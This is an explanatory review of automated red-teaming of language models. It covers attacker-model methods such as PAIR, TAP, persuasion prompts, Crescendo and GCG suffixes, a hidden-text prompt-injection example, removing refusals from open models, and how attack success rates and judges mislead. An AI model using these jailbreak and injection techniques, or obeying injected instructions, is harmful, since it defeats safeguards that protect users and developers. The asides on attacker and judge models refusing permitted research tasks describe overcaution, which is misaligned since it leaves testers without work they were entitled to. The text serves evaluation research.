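# Language models as attackers in AI red-teaming: which models are used and how well they attack

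## How one language model is used to attack another

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to find its faults before somebody else does. In a language model, these faults are behaviours such as explaining how to make a weapon, insulting the user, repeating private text from the training data, or carrying out an order that a stranger hid in an email. At first, developers hired people to write hostile messages and read the replies, and used the failures to train the model further.

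Language models now do much of the writing of attack messages. The attacker model writes the messages, the target model answers them, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a success for the attacker. The judge can be a third model, a short program or a person. One model can also fill two of these roles. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had each attacker grade the target's replies during the attack and used a separate judge only for the final count.

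### From hand-written tests to generated ones

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to have a language model write test cases on a large scale. An earlier generator had learned from about 50,000 hand-written examples, but this one needed none. The study used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, as both attacker and target. One copy wrote questions by continuing a list of questions to ask someone, and another copy, prompted to behave as a chatbot, answered them. A smaller classifier marked 18,444 of the half a million answers as offensive, a rate of 3.7%.

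The rate rose above 40% when the team trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high score (here, the classifier's estimate that the reply was offensive). But the attacker's questions became repetitive. In that run, 78% contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible tended to work. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this mode collapse, meaning that the attacker keeps repeating whatever has already succeeded. With a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those of paid human adversaries, though fewer of them drew offensive replies.

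The plainest reason to automate attacks is cost. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports that a successful attack on a weakly defended target cost about three cents and took about 34 seconds. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) also points out that testing by hand cannot cover the rare situations that arise when a model is widely used. Automated tests can also be repeated in the same way on last month's model and this month's, using the same attacker with the same settings, which no human tester can quite do. Panfilov and colleagues could compare more than 600 pairings of attacker and target because models filled both roles.

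Human testers still find weaknesses that attacker models miss. In the comparison by Perez and colleagues, 36% of the human adversaries' questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% to 19% of the generated ones, so the two groups were probing different weaknesses. Panfilov and colleagues list several strategies that human testers discovered and that automated pipelines tend not to find unaided, such as rephrasing a request in the past tense or splitting it into pieces. These strategies transfer well between models. Panfilov and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which the most capable attacker models performed about as well as experienced human red-teamers. But the instructions for an attacker model usually include examples that people chose, so some of the model's apparent ingenuity comes from those people.

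### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. In a harmless example, a developer trains a chatbot not to swear, and a user persuades it to write a rant about inflation full of swearing. Only the user talks to the model, and the fault lies in the model's output.

The problem in prompt injection is whose instructions the model follows, and the output itself may be harmless. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a translation app whose developer has told the model to translate whatever the user types. The user makes a direct injection by typing a request to ignore that instruction and print a silly sentence instead. In an indirect injection, the instruction arrives in content that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a gardening website might include a line, in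 white text on a white background, telling any AI system to end its summary with praise for tulips. When a visitor asks an assistant to summarise the page, the summary ends with that praise.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect version and showed it working against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser, including text the user could not see. An attacker can leave the instruction on a page and wait, or email it to the victim. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the underlying weakness is that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The format does not mark the gardening page as data rather than instructions.

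People use these terms inconsistently. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definition, which requires a developer's trusted prompt to be joined to someone else's untrusted text. NIST instead treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack. The distinction between injection and jailbreaking matters in practice because it determines what the judge should look for. A judge that checks replies for harmful content would not flag the translation app or tulips examples.

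Attacks also differ in the access they need. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output probabilities. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the reply, like an ordinary customer of a closed model (one available only through its developer's service). Attacks written by a language model generally need only black-box access, so they can be tried on nearly any target.

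### The basic loop

A test starts from a goal, which researchers usually take from a shared list so that they can compare results. HarmBench, one of the most common lists, contains 510 behaviours that Mazeika and colleagues judged most reasonable people would not want a public model to exhibit. They wrote the behaviours using four AI companies' usage policies as a guide, and the topics range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and misinformation. Four hundred behaviours are text only, and 110 come with an image. A hundred of the text behaviours include a background passage that the request refers to, which makes them hard to satisfy with a search engine and a better test of what the model itself adds.

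Given a goal, the loop that Chao and colleagues describe runs like this:

1. The tester writes the goal into the attacker's instructions, along with some advice on strategy and a few examples.
2. The attacker proposes a message $P$.
3. The target receives $P$ and returns a reply $R$.
4. The judge scores the pair.
5. If the score falls short, $P$, $R$ and the score go back to the attacker, which writes a new message. The loop stops at the first success or when the budget of attempts runs out.

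The attacker searches for a $P$ such that $\mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R)=1$, where $R$ is a sample from the target's distribution of replies to $P$. The attacker's parameters stay fixed, so it learns about the target only from the record of failed attempts in its context, unlike the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. The result also depends on step 4, because a judge that is too lenient ends the search early and reports a false success.

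### Four versions of the loop

The success rates that follow are for models from 2023 and 2024. They are useful for comparing methods, but are little help in predicting how well a current model would resist attack.

PAIR, the method of Chao and colleagues, uses nearly the simplest form of the loop, a single line of refinement in which each message revises the last. Before each new message, the attacker writes a short assessment of why the previous one failed. The target has no memory of earlier attempts. PAIR ran 30 such lines side by side, each at most three messages deep, because most successes came on the first or second message and very long lines got stuck repeating themselves. A good part of its success therefore comes from making many separate starts, and refinement contributes less than one might expect. The starts used three styles of instruction: role-play, logical appeal and appeal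 to authority. Role-play alone produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks against Vicuna, an open-weight chat model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain). Across 100 goals, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Meta's Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, a method that branches into several revisions of each message instead of following a single line. In each round, the attacker writes four variations of each surviving message. An evaluator model discards the variations that have strayed from the goal, and the target answers the rest. The ten highest-scoring variations go on to the next round, for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation and no discarding.

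Removing either of the two additions weakened the attack in tests against GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84% of goals with 22.5 queries on average. When off-topic messages were not discarded, it succeeded on 72% and needed 55.4 queries, probably because those messages sometimes filled all ten places and pushed out the useful ones. Without branching, it succeeded on only 48%, even though it got 40 fresh starts per goal and any success counted, so repetition alone did not make up for the loss of branching.

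In this study, PAIR succeeded on 60% of goals against GPT-4, while its inventors had reported 48%. The two tests used different attackers, judges, goals and versions of GPT-4, and such differences make success rates hard to compare across papers.

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and communication research, such as expert endorsement, storytelling and time pressure, and had a model rewrite each plain request using a chosen technique. They call the result a persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP). In the simplest version, the attacker goes through the list without revising its prompts, and a judge identifies which ones worked. In a second stage, the researchers trained the attacker on its own successes. They report success on more than 92% of goals within ten trials against GPT-3.5, GPT-4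 and Llama 2. Llama 2 had resisted PAIR almost completely, so a target that withstands one style of attack can evidently be weak against another, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the two studies used different goals and judges.

Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) begin with a harmless general question, then build each message on the target's last answer, asking for slightly more each time. They compare this to a salesman's foot-in-the-door technique. Unlike PAIR's target, Crescendo's target sees the earlier exchanges, and the attack works because a model tends to continue in the direction of text it has already written. Each of the attacker's messages looks innocent alone, so a filter that checks only the user's messages has little to detect. When the target refuses, the attacker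 withdraws the message and tries another from the same point.

Crescendo was first done by hand and then automated with a tool in which a language model writes the questions. On a common set of goals, the tool beat earlier methods by 29 to 61% on GPT-4. *PsychoPass* (2026) still uses Crescendo, running the version in PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, with a limit of eight turns and two withdrawals.

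Unlike these four methods, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) has no attacker model and does not produce readable text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) append a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to a forbidden request and adjust the string to minimise the loss $-\log p(y^\star \mid x)$, where $x$ is the whole input and $y^\star$ is an opening in which the model agrees to help. At each step, the program uses the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each token, to find promising replacements, then tries a batch of them and keeps the best.

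GCG needs white-box access, though strings found on open models also worked on some closed ones. It also uses far more queries than PAIR. Chao and colleagues gave GCG about 256,000 queries per goal and PAIR at most 90. GCG's strings look like gibberish, which makes them easy to filter. A check for improbable text cut GCG's success against Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%.

### Which model should attack?

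PAIR can use any model that follows instructions as the attacker. Chao and colleagues tried three against Vicuna, and GPT-3.5, which they counted as the largest, did worst, succeeding on 69% of goals. Vicuna itself succeeded on 78%, and Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, on 88%. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 did worse because it had more safety training, which gets in the way of writing attacks, and because the open models were easier to hold to the required output format.

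Zeng and colleagues also found that safety-trained models often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they trained a version of GPT-3.5 to do it. A later persuasion study, *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025), instead used WizardLM-Uncensored, an open model without the usual refusals. Russinovich and colleagues found that refusals affected judging too. GPT-4, acting as judge, sometimes wrote that the target had completed the task but refused to declare a success, on the grounds that doing so would break its safety rules. They added a second judge to check the first.

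For a while, therefore, researchers mostly settled for attackers with light safety training, mainly Vicuna and Mixtral. These models were weak even then, so a low success rate could mean either that the target was robust or that the attacker was not capable enough.

One way to get a stronger attacker is to take a capable open-weight model and alter it so that it no longer declines harmful requests. Panfilov and colleagues did this to 22 models so that a model's unwillingness to attack would not be mistaken for a lack of skill. Anyone with a model's parameters can make a refusal-removed version, including people who don't intend to use it for testing.

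Some models can act as attackers without modification. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, may accept the role and plan a whole conversation from short instructions. In *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a survey since updated to 2026, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat attacks by autonomous agents as a separate category and see a shift towards them in 2025 and 2026.

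Models that companies sell through their own services are often even more capable, but they may refuse some of the work. These refusals can distort a test unnoticed, because in the final count an attack that was never written looks the same as one the target resisted.

The remaining method is to train a model to attack, which builds on Perez and colleagues' experiment with rewards. A small open-weight model trained against many targets can be cheap to run and may beat much larger models that lack this training, if its makers can stop it from repeating one kind of attack, as Perez and colleagues' model did with its questions about invisibility. An AI developer can also train a large model this way and keep it private. The developer can use it to test new models before release, and it need never refuse to attack, but outsiders cannot rerun the tests and have to rely on the developer's account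 of how well it attacks.

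## What an attack success rate measures

Most results in this field are attack success rates (ASRs), the share of attack goals that a judge counts as reached. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare these rates without good grounds. If one attack scores 65% and another 40%, the difference shows which attack is better only if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and measure those quantities validly.

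The paper compares this to a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug are alive after three. These figures wouldn't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part, because some of its patients will die in the third year. Chouldechova and colleagues think that comparisons of attacks often make this mistake, and that readers can't easily tell because many papers define success vaguely.

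They propose that testers first write down a probabilistic threat model, $\mathcal{M}=(s,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{C})$. The success criterion $s$ defines which replies really count as the bad behaviour. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of goals the tester cares about, and the test goals are meant to be a sample from it. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover what the attacker knows and may do, such as whether it can practise on the target beforehand. The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at a goal into one verdict. Together, the threat model and this rule determine $\alpha$, the probability that the attack reaches a goal drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.

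Testers don't observe $\alpha$ directly. They estimate it using a judge in place of $s$ and a list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$, and the ASR is that estimate. Giving one attacker more attempts changes $\alpha$ itself, so its rate no longer measures the same quantity as its rival's. A bad judge doesn't change $\alpha$ but makes the estimate wrong. A criterion can also be precise but useless. The paper gives the example of defining bad behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", which a program could measure perfectly.

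None of this applies to red-teaming that only looks for examples. A tester who wants to know whether a model can leak private data needs only one real leak, not a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an existence proof, and point out that this kind of red-teaming also finds faults nobody had thought to look for.

### Repeated attempts

If every attempt on a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

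$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

A best-of-N rate counts a goal as reached if any of N attempts succeeds, so it can be very high even when individual attempts nearly always fail. An attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, and one with a 1% chance per attempt has a 98% chance over 392 attempts.

The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared its own method with GCG, the gradient-based search for suffixes, on Llama 2 13B Chat. The study's method left the request unchanged and tried 49 combinations of the settings that control how the model picks its words. It drew eight replies from each, and a scoring model chose the most promising of the 392 replies for the judge. GCG optimised a suffix for 500 steps and got a single reply. The study reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for GCG,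 and concluded that its method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two rates estimate different things. They suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using suffixes found during its search.

They also reran the experiment with different settings. With one reply per request, the success rate on the 13B model stayed near 0.2 under almost all of them. But the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of them went from practically no chance of success to a small one, which can be enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

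This suggests comparing any attack that makes many attempts with a simple baseline of sending the plain request just as often. A large comparison by Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per goal but sent the plain requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent those plain requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat, 83% succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, which used a different judge, the best of the 17 methods scored 88% on that model and most of the others scored less than 60%.

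The 83% is probably too high as an estimate of real harm. It comes from a temperature of 2.0, at which a model's text tends to become incoherent, and many of the requests were mild. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the test on the same model with 50 requests that were more clearly harmful and a common default temperature of 0.8. They made each request without any attack. No request succeeded when they asked once. When they asked 100 times, a model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%. The effect is smaller here but still large.

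The formula holds only for a single goal with a fixed $p$, and putting in an average rate gives the wrong answer when $p$ differs between goals. One attacker might have a 10% chance on every goal, while another always succeeds on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest. Both score 10% with one attempt per goal, but with 25 attempts the first scores 93% and the second still scores 10%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a real case. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes random small changes to the text of a request did worse than a trained attacker with one attempt, but better with 15 attempts.

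They model the spread of $p$ across goals with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. For large $N$ this gives

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The exponent $a$ depends on how many goals have a success chance close to zero. If there are many, $a$ is small and extra attempts help slowly. From 100 attempts per goal, the method predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by 12. The model assumes that attempts are independent, however, and an attacker that learns from its failures, like the one in PAIR, breaks that assumption.

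Changing how many replies each method can collect can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues compared a fixed science-fiction template, which got one reply per goal, with a method that repeatedly rewrites the request and could collect up to 25. Rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When they allowed both methods at most five replies, the template led by 66% to 16%. Rewriting also started from one point instead of five in the second comparison, so the results don't show whether this or the lower reply limit reduced its success rate more.

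### When the judge is wrong

A judge makes two kinds of error, and their effect on the ASR is easy to calculate. Let the true-positive rate (TPR) be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-positive rate (FPR) the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. With one attempt per goal, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

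Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. Suppose the attack really succeeds half the time against both, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On system A, the judge's TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, so the expected ASR is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On system B, the rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so the expected ASR is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, and checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this.

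The paper cites one such difference, from a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of refusing for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models. HarmBench found that success rates fall as targets write longer replies. The paper suggests that this is probably because the judge's errors depend on length, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless. The judge's errors can also vary with the attack. A gibberish suffix may cause the target to write a rambling reply that the judge mistakes for help, and a fluent message from an attacker model is less likely to do so.

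False positives matter most when the true rate is low, as it should be for a well-defended target. Take a true rate of 0.05 and a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. The expected ASR is 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14, nearly three times the truth, and about two thirds of the reported successes are false. A target that never gave in would still score 0.10. If both error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

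$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

The correction is only as good as the error rates, which have to come from replies by the same target to the same attack.

Repeated attempts make false positives more likely. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, then an attacker that gets 25 replies per goal will appear to succeed on about 40% of goals even if the target refuses every time. An attacker that sees the judge's score after each message can raise this figure further by learning which messages lead to errors by the judge.

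### How reliable judges are

Several studies from 2026 have measured judges' error rates. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. HarmBench's own classifier, which was trained for this job, caught 97% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. The other three judges were small general chat models with a short grading instruction, and they caught 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful replies. These figures imply an ASR of 45% using the human labels, 53% using the classifier, and 36%, 8% or 3% using the chat models. Gao did not tune the instruction, and larger models would very likely do better, so the results are weak evidence about the best judges now available. However, some researchers do use small models as judges because they are cheap.

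The choice of judge can also change which attack comes out on top. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues scored eight attacks on three small open-weight models in three ways. Keyword matching passes any reply that contains no standard phrase of refusal. A trained classifier gives each reply a risk score. The last judge, Qwen3-30B, follows written instructions to rate how specific and convincing the answer is. Averaged over the three targets, three of the attacks scored as follows:

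| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Persuasive prompts (PAP) | 62% | 7% | 53% |

The translation attack was the best of the eight under the first two judges and the worst under Qwen3-30B. Of the 50 final replies from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it. The order of PAIR and PAP, which both use an attacker model, also depends on the judge. It is hard to say which ranking is right, because nobody labelled the replies independently, and Qwen3-30B had also written the PAP prompts and guided PAIR's search.

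*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on replies to five kinds of attack and found that four widely used safety judges did little better than chance. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 slightly scrambled copies of a request, had the highest reported success rate. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful.

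However, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which make up most of the targets' replies and which judges usually classify correctly, so the result describes accuracy on hard cases. Those cases are still the ones that matter for an attack like Best-of-N, which keeps trying until the judge counts a reply as harmful.

Researchers who checked the judge in their own experiments mostly found better agreement. In *PISmith* (2026), a study of prompt injection, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with two human annotators on 196 of 200 outcomes. In *RedDarwin* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, two annotators agreed with the judge on 95 and 96 of 100 replies. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three judges on 279 conversations labelled by two doctoral students in cybersecurity. The best had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and the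 share of real cases caught) of 86%, and the other two scored 66% and 62%.

Part of the explanation may be that the questions differ. It is easier to judge whether a reply carried out a particular injected instruction than whether it gave meaningful help with a crime. The mix of easy and hard replies also differs between samples. So a high agreement figure from one study doesn't transfer to another with a different attacker, even if the judge is the same.

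Some errors come from the judge's inconsistency. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. Compared with a single verdict, this lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, and PAIR's fell from 96% to 80%. The drop vanished when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so random variation in its verdicts had caused it, though a judge at zero temperature can still be consistently wrong. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, but the test set was small.

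### Goals that are not harmful

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate is misleading if the test requests are badly chosen. The 160 requests in the comparison by Chu and colleagues were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, yet between 31% and 52% of them succeeded at the first attempt with no jailbreak, depending on the target model. In some categories the share was above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous. One, filed under adult content, asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

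They checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy of the time and judged that answering one would clearly have broken it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several only asked whether the model could help with a campaign, so a model that said yes and asked for details might count as jailbroken. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category and took it as a sign that the policy was failing. A list like this also inflates the success rates of weak attackers and narrows the gap between them and strong ones, since all attackers succeed on the easy items.

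### Checking what an agent did

When the target is an agent that can send emails or run commands, a program can often judge whether an attack succeeded. The tester defines success as an event, such as a payment to a certain account, and the program checks the record of the agent's actions for that event. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt-injection tests, as working this way. The program gives the same answer every time for the same record, and a persuasive tone doesn't affect the result.

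An exact check can be too strict, however. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of five benchmarks relied mainly on exact checks, and argues that these miss attacks that succeed in substance but don't match the expected string. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses a compromise. Programs check the agent's actions, and a model answers one yes-or-no question about free-text outcomes alone, such as the body of an email.

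*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored the same agent runs with both a model judge and program checks, using 19 models and 26,220 attacks without defences. On average, the judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful and the program checks counted 15.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16.8% with the judge and 7.5% with the program checks, while GPT-5.4 scored 12.6% and 19.6%, so which model looks safer depends on the scoring method. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it missed real successes. Its agreement with people was 0.53 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A majority vote of three model judges from different companies reached 0.92.

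Program checks can also fail in less obvious ways. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied Agent Security Bench, which tests whether an injected instruction can get an agent to use an attacker's tool. In four runs, the server rejected every request because of a formatting problem, and the benchmark reported an ASR of 0%, as if the agent had resisted every attack. The order of the tools also affected the ASR. Listing them alphabetically instead of in reverse raised it from 29.5% to 48.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, because the names of the attackers' tools begin with capital letters and so came first.

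As a defence, a warning in the agent's instructions stopped 110 previously successful attacks on the model Mistral Nemo. In 76 of those cases, the agent used no tools for either the attacker or the user. The program correctly counted these attacks as failures, but an agent that does nothing isn't secure in any useful sense.

### Comparing attackers fairly

To find out which of two models attacks better, a tester has to keep everything else in the experiment the same, including the targets, their versions and settings, and the goals. Many papers understate how much the number of goals matters. With 50 goals and a true success rate near 50%, each result has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so a ten-point lead is weak evidence unless it recurs in further runs.

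The attackers being compared also need the same budget, and a limit on messages to the target covers only part of it. One attacker may write ten drafts for each message it sends, or query a second model for advice. Reporting success at several budgets helps, because an attacker that leads after one attempt may trail after 50. Sending the target plain requests as many times as the attacks shows how much of the success comes from the attacker's writing.

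The same judge should score both attackers, but that doesn't guarantee equal treatment, as the example of systems A and B shows. One attacker might favour fiction and get stories from the target, while the other gets lists of instructions, and the judge may be more accurate on one kind of reply. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each attack method and each target. Using a different judge for the final count from the one that guided the attack is also safer.

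An attack success rate needs a separate rule for refusals by the attacker. In early trials for *ADVERSA* (2026), by Owiredu-Ashley, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. The project then trained an attacker to avoid this, but it still refused three times in 15 conversations. All three refusals came when the target was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which therefore faced fewer attacks than the other targets and looked somewhat more resistant than it was.

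Suppose an attacker model refuses 40 of 100 goals and succeeds on 30 of the other 60. Its success rate is 30% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the tester leaves them out. The 30% rate measures how useful the model is as a testing tool in its current state. The 50% rate is closer to a measure of its skill, but only on the goals it accepted, which are probably the milder ones. To compare its skill with that of another model that attempted all 100 goals, the tester would have to score both on the same 60.

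## Open-weight models with refusals removed: a study of 600 pairings

Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from their 22 attacker models so that differences between attackers facing the same target would mostly reflect skill.

The study's purpose was to find out what happens to red-teaming as models improve. A tester who uses an older attacker on a newer target may be in what the paper calls a weak-to-strong position, where the target is more capable than the attacker. A low success rate might then show only that the attacker was outmatched.

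### How the study worked

The attackers came from four open-weight families: Meta's Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. There were 29 targets, some of them closed models, and the paper reports on more than 600 of the 638 possible pairings. The attackers tried to elicit 50 behaviours from HarmBench, using four methods in which a language model writes the kind of message a human red-teamer might write.

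The study counted a goal as reached if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded, and a separate judge made the final count.

The researchers measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam of about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options per question. The score is convenient for prediction because developers usually report one of this kind when they release a model, so a tester can look it up before running any attacks. However, the exam does not test attacking, so the score can miss anything specific to attacking.

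An earlier version of the paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covered more than 500 pairings and called the main result a "scaling law". The 2026 ICLR conference version calls it a "scaling curve", which is a better name because the line is fitted to a few dozen models.

### What makes a good attacker

Once Panfilov and colleagues had removed the models' refusals, more capable models were better attackers. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. This result was not obvious in advance, because GPT-3.5 had done poorly as an attacker in the PAIR experiments.

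Scores on the exam's social-science subjects tracked attack success more closely than scores on its science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) subjects. One possible explanation is that jailbreaking depends largely on persuasion, and that a model which knows more psychology is better at choosing an approach and guessing how the target will respond. Because of this possibility, Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

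The evidence for that reading is fairly thin. Answering exam questions about psychology is different from persuading anyone, and the study did not measure persuasion separately. Scores in different subjects also tend to rise together, so the study is comparing two good predictors. It does so with only 22 models from four families, and models in the same family share much of their training. Differences in calculation skill could also explain the result. Many STEM questions need long calculations, and a developer can improve a model's calculation a great deal without changing how well it writes or follows a conversation. STEM scores would then be a noisier guide to the general ability that attacking needs, even if knowing psychology did not help a model attack.

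A capable attacker could also have succeeded because it was better at grading. In these methods, the attacker uses its grades to decide which messages to develop and which to present as its best, so a stronger model has an advantage in both attacking and grading. Panfilov and colleagues separated the two roles and found that a better judge improved the selection of attacks but not the attacks themselves.

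This means that a tester who passes every attempt to a reliable final judge gains little from a stronger grader inside the loop, and would do better to spend the money on a stronger attacker. A good grader helps much more when the tester can send only one message to the real target, because they have to choose that message from many drafts.

### The capability gap

The attacker's score is only half of the prediction, since the same attacker does worse against a more capable target. Panfilov and colleagues combine the two scores into a capability gap:

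$$\delta=\mathrm{logit}(c_a)-\mathrm{logit}(c_t),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $c_a$ and $c_t$ are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, written as fractions. The logit, or log-odds, turns a fraction between 0 and 1 into a number with no upper or lower limit. A positive gap means the attacker is more capable than the target.

Rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and from 0.85 to 0.95 are the same size if the plain scores are subtracted, but the second removes two thirds of the remaining errors and is three times as large as the first on the log-odds scale.

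For a fixed target, the log-odds of attack success rise roughly in a straight line with the gap. Success falls sharply once the target overtakes the attacker, and the fit has an $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the gap accounted for all the variation. The median line is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=1.73\,\delta-0.79.$$

When the two models have equal scores, $\delta$ is zero and the log-odds of success are −0.79. Converting back gives $1/(1+e^{0.79})$, or about 31%.

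For example, an attacker that scores 0.62 has log-odds of 0.49 and a target that scores 0.85 has log-odds of 1.73, so the gap is about −1.25. Multiplying the gap by the slope and adding the intercept gives log-odds of −2.94, a predicted success rate of about 5%. If the models swap roles, the gap becomes +1.25 and the predicted rate is about 80%.

The table shows what the median line predicts for some other pairings. The scores are only illustrative.

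| Attacker's score | Target at 0.62 | Target at 0.75 | Target at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.62 | 31% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 0.85 | 80% | 58% | 31% |

To reach half of its goals, an attacker needs a gap of 0.79/1.73, or about 0.46, which means its odds of answering an exam question correctly must be about 1.6 times the target's. For example, it needs a score of 0.72 against a target that scores 0.62, and 0.90 against a target that scores 0.85.

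Each column of the table shows how the risk to an unchanged system grows as attackers improve. If the target scores 0.62 and the best attacker anyone can download improves from 0.62 to 0.85, the predicted success rate rises from 31% to 80%, so a safety test done at release can go out of date even if the target stays the same. This is why Panfilov and colleagues say that better open models increase the risk to existing systems.

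### Does capability protect the target?

The evidence is stronger for the attacker's half of the formula than for the target's. With a fixed target, only the attacker's score changes the gap, so the line for one target shows how success grows as attackers improve, but not whether the target's own capability protects it. Testing that requires comparing the lines for different targets, which would coincide if success depended only on the gap.

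At least four targets, all early Llama models, resisted attack far better than their capability predicts, consistent with Llama 2's resistance to PAIR. A developer can evidently make a model of modest ability hard to jailbreak. The median line is therefore better used as a baseline. If a target is jailbroken much less often than the line predicts, something besides general capability is probably protecting it, and safety training is the obvious candidate.

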